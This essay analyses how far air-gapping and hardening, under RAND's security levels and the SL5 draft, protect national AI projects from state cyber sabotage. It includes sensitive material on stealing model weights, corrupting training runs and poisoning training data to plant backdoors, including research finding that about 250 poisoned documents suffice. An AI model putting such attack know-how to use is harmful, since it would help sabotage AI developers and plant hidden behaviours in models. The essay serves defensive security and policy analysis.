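# How far air-gapping and hardening protect national AI projects from cyber sabotage

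## Cyber sabotage and the hardened national project

Cyber sabotage is the use of software to corrupt or disable someone else's system. Since 2025 a number of strategists have expected states to use it against the few projects, nearly all of them in the United States and China, that build the most capable artificial intelligence. A state takes the cyber option when it tries to stop or slow a rival's AI project with software alone. Hardening is any measure the rival takes to make its project more difficult to steal from, corrupt or halt, such as isolating networks, controlling hardware, vetting staff and protecting sites.

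The motive for sabotage is fear of what a rival could do with the finished system. Several American developers say they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how this looks to foreign governments. A country that alone possessed such systems might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. According to the paper, it is deeply uncertain whether AI could provide this advantage. But a government that thinks its survival may be at stake can start planning before it is certain.

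The narrow gap between American and Chinese AI strengthens the motive for sabotage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones in late 2026, and quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that "every month counts". That lead is short enough for a delay of a few months to matter. Both sides can have this motive, since the trailing state wants time to catch up and the leading state wants to stay ahead.

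Cyber sabotage looks attractive mainly in comparison with a military strike. In September 2026 a former Obama administration official urged the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) identifies him as Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such a strike would kill people on foreign soil and leave no doubt about who ordered it. A cyber intrusion need not kill anyone, and the state behind it can deny it. The intrusion can also go unnoticed, and a fault that nobody recognises as sabotage may keep slowing the victim's work for weeks or months.

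The best-known case for taking sabotage seriously is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a destabilizing AI project is relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from covert operations that degrade its work to physical damage that disables its infrastructure. They infer that any state seeking a monopoly on advanced AI would invite a crippling response, and that rivals are therefore already close to a stand-off like the nuclear one, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the proposal as a regime in which the threat of sabotage gives the United States and China a reason to hold back dangerous development. Wildeford and Delaney,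 among others, dispute whether that threat would deter anyone in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) cites both sides.

The strategic argument rests on the technical premise that sabotage is easy, which critics immediately challenged. They said a target could defend against attacks over the network by simply air-gapping its cluster, which means leaving it with no connection to outside networks. They knew that the Stuxnet operation had once gotten malicious software into an isolated Iranian nuclear site, but they regarded it as a single success that had required years of planning and an enormous budget.

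That objection depends heavily on air-gapping being simple. A frontier AI project is a large organisation with many suppliers, so disconnecting it from the internet does not seal it off.

### What a frontier project consists of

Modern AI capability comes largely from computing power, data and algorithms, a division that Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The computing power comes from specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres along with the networking, power supply and cooling they need. In a training run, these chips process a huge body of data and adjust, step by step, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The finished numbers are the model's weights.

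A model's weights are a very valuable file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took thousands of processor-years to train, at a reported cost of $78 million. Running a model costs a tiny fraction of that, so a thief who copies the file gets most of the benefit without most of the expense. The file for a model of that class is several terabytes, which makes it awkward to smuggle out. Developers keep it mainly in data centres, although *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some laboratories have also allowed copies on researchers' own machines.

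The algorithms are harder to pin down. They include the methods and design know-how that let a developer get more from the same chips, and they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A researcher can give away an important algorithm in conversation, so the staff are as much a target as the machines.

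Suppliers are another route for sabotage. Chips, network equipment, software, cooling plant and much of the training data keep coming from outside for as long as the project grows, and they enter it whether or not it has an internet connection.

### Theft, corruption and outage

An attacker can harm such a project through theft of secrets, corruption of work or models, or outages that make systems unavailable. Arguments about sabotage often conflate these harms. Security engineers call the corresponding aims of defence confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts all three as objectives. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with the major laboratories on defences against the most capable states.

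Theft shrinks the victim's lead but does not stop its project. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while stolen know-how can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. For a state that wants to halt a rival, theft is at most a first step, since access that allows copying may also allow tampering.

Corruption slows the victim, especially when nobody notices it. An attacker might tamper with training data, experiment code or the model itself, so that the project spends weeks on results it will have to discard, or ends up with a model it cannot trust. Defence is weak because hostile content is hard to detect, a problem that has little to do with networks. Thiergart and colleagues require a project to screen all outside data for such content, but concede that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem.

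An outage, the bluntest of the three, stops the machines or cuts off the power or cooling they need. The victim knows immediately that something is wrong and can begin repairs, so the damage depends on how long the repairs take.

A defence against one harm may do nothing against another. A strict limit on how fast data can leave a building will hinder a thief who wants several terabytes of weights, but it does not keep poisoned data from coming in. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. There is little reason to steal those weights, but a corrupted training run or a data centre outage would hurt these developers as much as it would hurt an American company that keeps its weights secret.

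### RAND's levels of attack and security

Whether a project is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore defined five classes of attacking operation, based on their people, time and money, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the class it should withstand. An SL3 system, for instance, can probably thwart a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
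|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | About 10, or an insider with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
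| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The attacker at the top of this scale is the one that matters for a national AI project. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion, state infrastructure, and access that their agencies have built up over decades. That access may matter more than the money, because an agency may already have some of what it needs when a rival's project begins to look dangerous. According to RAND, a state that already owns the tools also pays far less for one more operation than an outsider would estimate from the cost of developing them.

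RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year but only a handful at level 5. A government would presumably use one of those few against a rival's AI project that it regarded as a threat to its survival. Planning for anything less than level 5 therefore assumes that no rival sees the project that way.

RAND designed the scale for the theft of weights and expressly excluded integrity and availability. Its SL5 benchmark might even make an outage worse, because it ranks security well above keeping systems running. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to diagnose an urgent fault, which is a sensible precaution against theft but could lengthen a stoppage caused by a saboteur. A high rating is some evidence of resistance to sabotage, since a thief and a saboteur need much the same access, but it does not measure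 how quickly a project would notice corruption or recover from an outage. The SL5 draft aims to address theft, corruption and outages, though it is only version 0.1 of a standard and leaves much of the detail open.

Specialists also disagree about what the upper levels require. RAND interviewed 32 experts. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a level 5 operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that could "plausibly" claim to thwart "most" such operations.

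### State ownership, high security and isolation

State ownership, high security and physical isolation affect the option of cyber sabotage in different ways, and a project can have any one of them without the others. Discussions of a hardened rival tend to combine all three by picturing a secret government laboratory in the desert with no connection to the outside world. Here, "national AI project" more broadly means any frontier effort that a state owns, directs or merely protects as a national security asset.

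State ownership does not make a system hard to penetrate. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Governments do have legal authority and experience that companies lack, above all in investigating people. The SL5 draft leaves open whether private employers can vet their staff well enough to defend against a level 5 attacker without government help.

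Governments can help protect AI laboratories without nationalizing them. Thiergart and colleagues write for private laboratories, with contributions from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They want those laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the same level. Under either plan, a company could still own its models while operating day to day much like a defence contractor.

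A system can also be highly secure without an air gap, up to a point. RAND's SL4 benchmark isolates the storage of weights and limits their output, but complete network isolation first appears at SL5. Anthropic seems to take this middle approach. According to an automated summary of a 2026 conference talk, *So you think you can airgap?*, remote research makes a true air gap impractical for the company, so it protects its weights by exploiting their size, which runs to terabytes and far exceeds the flow of legitimate traffic. The highest level of security does require an air gap. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods.

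The early objection to MAIM overlooks the case of isolation without security. A government in a hurry could disconnect a cluster but keep the same unvetted staff and uninspected chips, and admit the same visitors. That would block the easiest remote attacks but leave the other routes open, and RAND says explicitly that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

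*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), an April 2025 supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, describes China merging its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, moving its researchers to an air-gapped zone in early 2027 and reaching the highest level of security for its weights only towards the end of that year. In the scenario, American sabotage still slows the Chinese project by 40 per cent in December 2027, because American AI systems have by then become far better at hacking. The 40 per cent figure is a judgement informed by a poll of ten people at a security workshop, so it deserves little weight. The merger also appears not to have happened on schedule, since 80,000 Hours still describes a Chinese industry of separate technology companies and start-ups in late 2026. The scenario is still useful because it shows that a state could nationalize its AI project a year or more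 before properly hardening it.

Commercial developers have had a reason to stay connected to the internet, since customers reach their models through it, but that reason may weaken. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where a model is worth more for speeding up the laboratory's own work than for serving customers. Such a laboratory would lose less by disconnecting than today's companies would, and a rival state would have the most reason to attack it.

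## Deciding what an attack would have to achieve

A capable state can probably damage an AI laboratory, but the damage may not be enough to achieve what the state wants. If it wants time to catch up, for example, a week of broken servers will not provide it. Anyone judging the cyber option therefore has to settle which harm the attacker seeks, how long the delay must last, how capable the attacker is, and how sure it must be of success before it acts.

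The option is open to a state that can cause the harm it needs, for as long as it needs, with enough confidence. It is narrowed if the state could still get that result, but only at worse odds than it would like or by using one of its few top-priority operations. It is closed if even such an operation would almost certainly fail to cause the necessary delay. The same defences may close the option to one state and only narrow it for another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reason similarly about research know-how, describing the protection a particular secret would need against a given attacker instead of prescribing one standard for everything.

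### Which harm would hold a rival back

Wildeford and Delaney present theft as an alternative to sabotage because a state that can steal each new model need not fall far behind, even though the victim's project keeps running. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their essay that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. That is reasonable if the attacker only wants to avoid being left behind, but a state may also fear the system itself, for instance because its makers could lose control of it, and stealing a copy would not reduce that danger.

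Stealing American models may not be enough for a rival to catch up. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. A state in Russia's position would need to cause an outage or corrupt a project's work.

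An outage interrupts work, but the victim notices it at once and may recover quickly, partly because developers can restart a training run from a saved copy of the model. Software that physically destroys equipment would do more lasting harm, but it would have to reach most of the equipment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips vary in make and belong to different organisations, and an operator who sees an attack spreading can turn off the power. MIRI therefore expects a slowdown at most. This argument is stronger for a country's total computing power than for a single large cluster, where one operator may run thousands of nearly identical chips.

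Hidden corruption can delay a project longer because it keeps doing harm until someone finds it. If an attacker tampers with a training run in its first week and the staff discover this in the twelfth, every copy saved in between is suspect. The project may lose most of three months' work, plus the time it takes to find out what else the attacker touched. The tampering has to stay secret to cause this much delay. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that a victim who discovers a hostile operation can neutralise it fairly easily by revoking the intruder's access, repairing the flaw and removing the malicious software.

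Effective corruption is also hard to design. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, as MIRI notes, so a large disturbance is likely to show up early. The attacker needs a change small enough to escape notice yet large enough to ruin months of work, and may have only partial knowledge of the system. Confirming the result is even harder, because from outside, a project that has quietly repaired the damage looks much like one that has not found it.

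Suspicion that a model has been corrupted might cause some of the same harm as real corruption. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust them for sensitive military uses. A false claim requires no access to the models, so keeping intruders out does not directly counter it. The victim would need records and checks good enough to dismiss the claim, and without them it might spend months re-examining a sound model.

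### How long the delay would have to last

The American lead over China, which 80,000 Hours puts at about six months, is the natural starting point for deciding how much delay an attack would have to cause. Wildeford and Delaney described a similar gap for 2022 to 2025. If the American project stopped completely for six months while the Chinese one kept its pace, the Chinese project would catch up.

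An attack that slows a project must last longer than one that stops it to have the same effect. A project working at 60 per cent of its normal speed loses 0.4 months every month, so it would take 15 months to lose a six-month lead. The attacker must also avoid similar sabotage. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept progressing at a reduced speed. These exercises are a small sample, and their outcomes depend on what the players believe about sabotage, but they do show that a long campaign could delay both sides a great deal without changing who is ahead.

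The size of the lead is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has ten times China's computing power and estimates that this amounts to a lead of one to two years. That estimate is based on chips, whereas the six-month figure compares finished models. Methods spread quickly between the two countries, which may explain why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips. If the advantage in chips eventually shows up in the models, a six-month stoppage would still leave China behind.

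Wildeford and Delaney see the narrow gap as a reason to doubt that either state would come to dominate the other, and therefore that sabotage would be worth the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". A state that began this process a few months early might leave its rivals far behind.

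If they are right, the attacker needs to cause more delay than the narrow gap suggests. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by four. It would still begin the recursion two months before its rival, which might be enough to secure its lead. A partial delay is useful when progress is steady, because it shrinks the gap, but it may be nearly worthless when whoever starts the recursion first quickly widens their lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time for further attacks. They also cite another critic, David Abecassis, who says it could take only days or weeks, in which case the attack would have to succeed before the recursion began.

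Some proposals need much longer delays. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of sabotage to forestall destabilising projects for "some years", until states can verify each other's restraint. Delaney counts a campaign of attacks as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. He personally estimates about a 25 per cent chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow development by that much, including the effects of threats and physical attacks as well as software attacks.

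Delaying a national AI project by years would be difficult even with bombs. New chips keep arriving, better algorithms reduce the number a project needs, and a government can give the surviving machines to its leading developer. A determined state could therefore rebuild, and the attacker would have to keep striking. Most cyberattacks leave the chips intact, so cyberattacks alone would probably have to succeed repeatedly to keep a rival from advanced AI for years. Six months is a more reasonable benchmark for a single operation, though it is a convention based on today's estimated lead and would change if that lead did.

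### How capable the attacker is

An attacker's capability depends partly on how long it has had to prepare. On the five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues drew up for RAND, the strongest operations involve years of work. A government that waits until a rival's project looks dangerous may have only months to prepare.

Rushing can also make an attack less effective. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that improving the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation usually weakens the other two. His case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine found that these constraints limited the value of cyber operations. Maschmeyer (2022) goes further and argues that such operations tend to be less effective when the goal is more important and urgent. Stopping a rival's AI project at the last moment would be both extremely important and extremely urgent.

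Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's assessment overlooks several key factors. An article in War on the Rocks agrees that US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, sacrifices speed for control and intensity, and that operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. But it attributes the delay to an organisation built around the patience of intelligence work, and argues that reform could make the force faster. The current pace of operations may therefore be a poor guide to what a reorganised agency could do.

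An agency can also start preparing early. Hendrycks and Khoja note that cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, even when little is at stake.

### How sure the attacker must be

How confident an attacker must be of success depends on whether it intends to carry out the sabotage or only threaten it. A government that expects a rival to dominate it within a year might try a secret operation with a 30 per cent chance of success if it had no better option. However, a failed attempt could expose its methods and provoke retaliation.

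Sabotage may need much better odds of success to work as a threat than to be worth attempting. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state cannot credibly threaten sabotage unless it is confident the sabotage would work. MIRI says that deterrence by denial, which means convincing a rival that its project would fail, may be too weak unless the threat all but guarantees that failure. A likely delay of a few months is only a modest deterrent to a state that might gain world dominance.

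Hendrycks and Khoja set a lower standard. In their view, the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival must then divert resources from research to hardening. MIRI also accepts that cautious leaders might hold back if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment. None of these writers gives a figure for how much confidence is enough, but "all but guarantees" must mean well above even odds, and an attacker can rarely rehearse against the real target to find out whether its odds are that good.

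### Expected delay, with a worked example

Expected delay combines these judgements in one number. It is the chance that an attack works multiplied by the time it would cost the project. The chance that it works has two parts, since the attacker must first get access and then use that access to cause the intended harm:

Expected delay = chance of access × chance of effect given access × months lost

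The figures below are illustrative. They compare the same attack on an unhardened and a hardened project, and assume that a successful attack delays either project by four months.

| Project | Chance of access | Chance of effect given access | Months lost if it works | Chance of losing the full four months | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 months |
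| Hardened | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 3% | 0.12 months |

In this example, the unhardened project loses four months in 30 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, so its expected delay is 1.2 months. Hardening reduces the chance of losing four months to 3 per cent, which cuts the expected delay by 90 per cent. But expected delay doesn't show whether an attack could close a four-month gap. A disruption that always caused a 1.2-month delay would have the same expected delay as the attack on the unhardened project, yet it could never close that gap.

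If the attacker needs to delay the project by four months and will accept a 30 per cent chance of success, the attack is a viable option against the unhardened project. Hardening makes it much less viable. If the attacker needs a six-month delay, the attack would fall short with or without hardening, because even if it succeeded it would cause only a four-month delay, although it could still do real damage.

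A second attack could make up the difference. If two attacks were independent and their delays added up, the chance that both would succeed, causing a total delay of eight months, would be 9 per cent against the unhardened project and 0.09 per cent against the hardened one. Assuming independence is generous to the attacker, because once the victim has found the first intrusion, it will look for others and repair the flaw that let the attacker in.

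The result also depends on when the hardening happens. The 0.1 chance of access assumes that the attacker has to break in after the defences are in place. If the attacker has already placed a foothold in the system or its suppliers (pre-positioned access) and hardening fails to remove it, the chance of access might stay at 0.6, with only the chance of effect falling to 0.3. The attacker would then have an 18 per cent chance of causing the full four months' delay, and the expected delay would be 0.72 months, six times the figure for the project that hardened in time.

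## Isolating the network

Disconnecting a project from the internet lowers the chance that an attacker gains access, which is the first term in the expected delay. The attacker can no longer break in remotely and has to rely on something the project brings inside. How much this helps depends on where the project draws the boundary and what still crosses it. The SL5 draft describes a design in enough detail to check both.

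### The design in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues start with an air-gapped network. A laboratory would train and study its models there and use them for its own work, but could not serve customers from it. The network can span several data centres and offices in different cities. Nobody can log in from home, because users must sit in a "Red Zone", a hardened and normally windowless area where wireless devices are banned.

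This network contains smaller, separately isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave holds the weights of the models the laboratory has decided to protect and the machines that must read those weights to train, run or examine the models. Most other computing stays outside, so only a small number of programs run near the weights, and the laboratory can set much stricter rules for those programs.

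Machines in an enclave run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. The cryptographic signature lets a machine confirm that nobody has altered the code since an authorised person approved it. Staff may not write and run code interactively in an enclave. The rules are looser in the wider network because researchers need to try things quickly. Unreviewed code, including experiments that AI models have designed and programmed themselves, may run there in confined environments with few privileges. An intruder in the wider network would therefore still be some way from the weights but already close to the research, which matters if the aim is to slow the project rather than steal from it.

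Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. A laboratory can have several enclaves, but no network link may join them directly, and data too large for the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted disks. This seriously restricts developers that spread one training run across several sites, because the machines in such a run normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rule. They mention an alternative in which sites synchronise once a day by carrying disks between them, but they describe it as speculative.

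The wider network may use long-distance cables that the laboratory does not control. The laboratory must encrypt each of these connections with at least two devices in series, made by different manufacturers. If one device has a flaw, accidental or planted, the other still protects the traffic. The US National Security Agency calls this the "Rule of Two". Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether it is enough, and they list the security of long-distance links against the most capable states as an open question.

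The paired encryptors also create a small opportunity for a saboteur to cause an outage. They fail closed, meaning they block traffic when they malfunction, so a fault in either one cuts the connection. Failing closed is the right choice for preventing theft. The draft also leaves open how to provide spares without weakening the protection.

### What a cap on outgoing data prevents

The last barrier against theft of the weights is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Like Anthropic's approach, it relies on the size of the weights. The answers and test results that need to leave are far smaller, so the limit can be set high enough to let them through but much too low for copying out the model. Because hardware enforces the limit, it works even if nobody notices the intruder.

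Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the cap and expect each laboratory to choose one that suits its models and its likely attackers. Suppose a laboratory has a 1-terabyte model and a cap of 100 kilobits a second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the sum is:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000 bits per second = 80,000,000 seconds, or about 2.5 years

The result depends heavily on the cap. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a larger model. It also shows how much ordinary text each line could carry, assuming 3,000 characters per page.

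| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 5 terabytes | Pages of text per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 12.7 years | 4 |
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months | 15 months | 40 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 46 days | 400 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours | 40,000 |

With a lead of about six months at stake, a theft that takes 2.5 years is hardly worth attempting, because the model would be obsolete before the transfer finished. At 1 megabit a second, the thief could have the smaller model in three months, well within that lead. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, would cut the transfer time on the 100-kilobit line to about eight months. These figures assume the thief can use the whole line. A real thief would have to share it with legitimate traffic, which would take longer, or crowd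 that traffic out and risk discovery.

A tight cap also limits the laboratory's own use of the model. Four pages a second is plenty for a few dozen people reading answers, but a laboratory running thousands of copies of a model as automated researchers would reach the cap immediately. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data. The laboratory can delete the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combine results inside the enclave. It can also have the protected model send out only a high-level plan, which weaker models in the wider network carry out. If the useful output is still not much smaller than the weights, they say, the cap no longer works and the laboratory needs another control.

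Even a very tight cap does little to protect research know-how, which takes up little space. A 50-page account of a new training method would pass through the 100-kilobit line in 12 seconds. Much of this material could leak without crossing that line, because the people who write it work in the wider network and take what they know home each evening.

### What still has to come in

A working project has to keep importing data and software, and the cap on outgoing data has no effect on this traffic. An equally strict cap on incoming data would be impractical for a project that imports terabytes of training data. It would also be of little use, because an attacker can corrupt a system with very little data, such as a few changed lines in a program.

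Thiergart and colleagues therefore assign a separate check to each kind of import. The last column below is inferred from how each check works.

| What enters | Check in the SL5 draft | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and other outside files | Staff hold the files in a physically separate staging area, software screens them, and people review what the software flags | Hostile content that the software does not recognise |
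| Code | Enclaves run only tested and signed code; elsewhere, unreviewed code runs in confinement | A hidden flaw that the testers miss and then sign |
| Updates | The laboratory assesses updates before installing them, and AI chips accept only firmware (their built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer | A harmful update with a genuine signature |
| Equipment | Inspectors look for counterfeits and tampering, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery | A modification that the inspection misses |
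| People | Only staff in the highest vetting tier enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times | Vetted staff who work for the attacker |

Signatures, which appear twice in the table, prove who approved a piece of code and that the code has not changed since. They do not prove that the code is safe, which depends on the testing done before it was signed. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and they say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

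The check on data has a similar weakness. Screening applies to everything a model might read, including prompts, images and configuration files as well as training text. Under the detailed rule, people then review only what the software has flagged or could not classify, and a laboratory with too much of this material may review only a sample. A well-disguised document that raises no alarm can therefore reach the internal network without anyone having read it.

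### Poisoned training data

Isolation gives the least protection against hostile content in training data, because detecting it reliably is still an unsolved problem, as Thiergart and colleagues concede. They require laboratories to screen data, fund research into better detectors, and record which detector version checked which data so that staff can rescreen it when detectors improve. Keeping these records is sensible, but rescreening cannot undo what a model has already learned from the data.

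Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, so larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. They poisoned each model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger.

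Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. With 250 documents it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training data. They contain about 2 megabytes of text, which even a 100-kilobit-per-second line would carry in under three minutes.

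Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They found it again when they poisoned the smaller datasets that developers use to adjust a finished model, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, and that this offsets the dilution.

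The result has important limits for sabotage. The experiment started with the poisoned documents already in the training data, so it did not measure how hard it is to get them there. The behaviours were simple, and more complex ones may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

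Later work gives mixed evidence on whether data poisoning survives filtering and training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted on public web pages would end up in a training set. The usual filters let through only 5.5 per cent of the planted text that a web crawler captured. These filters look for low-quality writing, not hostile intent, and they discarded ordinary comments at a similar rate. The planted text that got through shifted the models' preferences, but the effect faded during instruction tuning, one of the post-training stages. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 per cent. By contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived clean post-training in models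 of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned.

A saboteur who wants delay may also need something other than a backdoor. One possibility is to make the whole model worse, and here the share of bad data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared clean and poisoned models by how well they predicted ordinary text. They found that the loss of quality roughly followed a power law:

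Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative loss of quality, ε is the share of the data that is bad, and C and a are constants fitted to the results, which vary with the size of the model and the stage of training. To cause a given loss, an attacker has to supply more bad data as the training set grows. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 experiment, 0.1 per cent of the training data would be 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Developers also watch for a general loss of quality during training.

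Poisoning that is easy to carry out has a narrow, hidden effect, while poisoning that damages a model across the board is harder and more visible. A model that produces gibberish in response to one obscure phrase does not set a research programme back by months. The delay would come when the laboratory found the backdoor, or learned that there might be one, and had to decide whether to retrain. That delay would be real, but it depends on the laboratory's reaction, so an attacker who needs a six-month delay cannot count on it.

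Isolation does reduce the attacker's control over poison that gets in. In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker can watch what happens and adjust. Inside an isolated network, the attacker may be unable to send instructions or learn whether the attack has worked, and so has to get everything right in advance. In terms of the earlier formula, isolation lowers the chance of effect even where it does little to lower the chance of access.

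Much of a laboratory's training text comes from the public web, so a laboratory that disconnects next year will still hold text it gathered while connected. Any poisoned data in that text is a form of pre-positioned access, and the air gap will not remove it.

### Sealing a finished model

Isolation works much better for a model that is already trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for inference (running a trained model to get answers from it) that is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The design aims at SL5 and combines four measures.

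The centre is divided into strictly separate parts, so that a breach of one does not open the others. Data diodes physically let data flow one way only. An example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A centre that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, but diodes can keep requests and answers on separate paths. The third measure is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design obeys its stated rules in every possible case. Ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. RAND applies formal verification to the rules by which the separate parts exchange data and to other critical components, and keeps these components minimal. The fourth measure is to keep the software fixed.

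RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technology. This is a claim about feasibility rather than a report on a working site, since RAND also recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping. It says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design's stated aims are confidentiality and integrity, and do not include keeping the centre running through an attempted outage.

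Formal verification is harder to apply to research and training, mainly because their code keeps changing. A mathematical proof covers one design and has to be redone when someone changes the part it covers. That is manageable in a centre that runs the same software for months, but researchers change their code daily. They also have far more code. In the web version of Nevo's proposal, the Institute for Progress says that the codebases of leading AI laboratories can run to billions of lines. Nobody can formally verify software on that scale, and even ordinary review will miss things.

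The inputs also differ. A request to a finished model is usually short, has a known format and normally doesn't change the weights, so a malicious request may produce a bad answer without damaging the model for the next user. Training data is meant to change the weights, and a training run uses hundreds of billions of words or more, so any harmful material among them can become part of the model. Research also needs a steady supply of new people, ideas and equipment, whereas an inference centre can operate with a small staff and a fixed set of machines.

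This limits how well the RAND design protects against cyber sabotage. A state that wants to delay a rival's next model will target research and training, the stages that are hardest to seal. A sealed inference centre protects the rival's existing model, which is valuable if the model is in military use, but it doesn't remove any backdoor the model picked up in training.

The distinction becomes less clear in a laboratory that has automated much of its research, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend SL5 for. Such a laboratory does its research by running the finished model. The model writes new code, other machines execute it, and the results return to the model as input. The SL5 draft places these experiments outside the enclaves. The weights stay behind the stricter boundary, but the experiments and the improvements they produce rely on the looser one for protection.

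### How isolation fails and where an assessor would look

An air gap shown on a network diagram may not exist in practice. Nevo lists several ways to bypass a security system, including incorrect configuration, copies of sensitive data in less secure places, and login methods weaker than the official one. Attackers don't need exceptional skill to exploit these weaknesses, which staff mostly create while trying to get their work done. An assessor can check for each of them.

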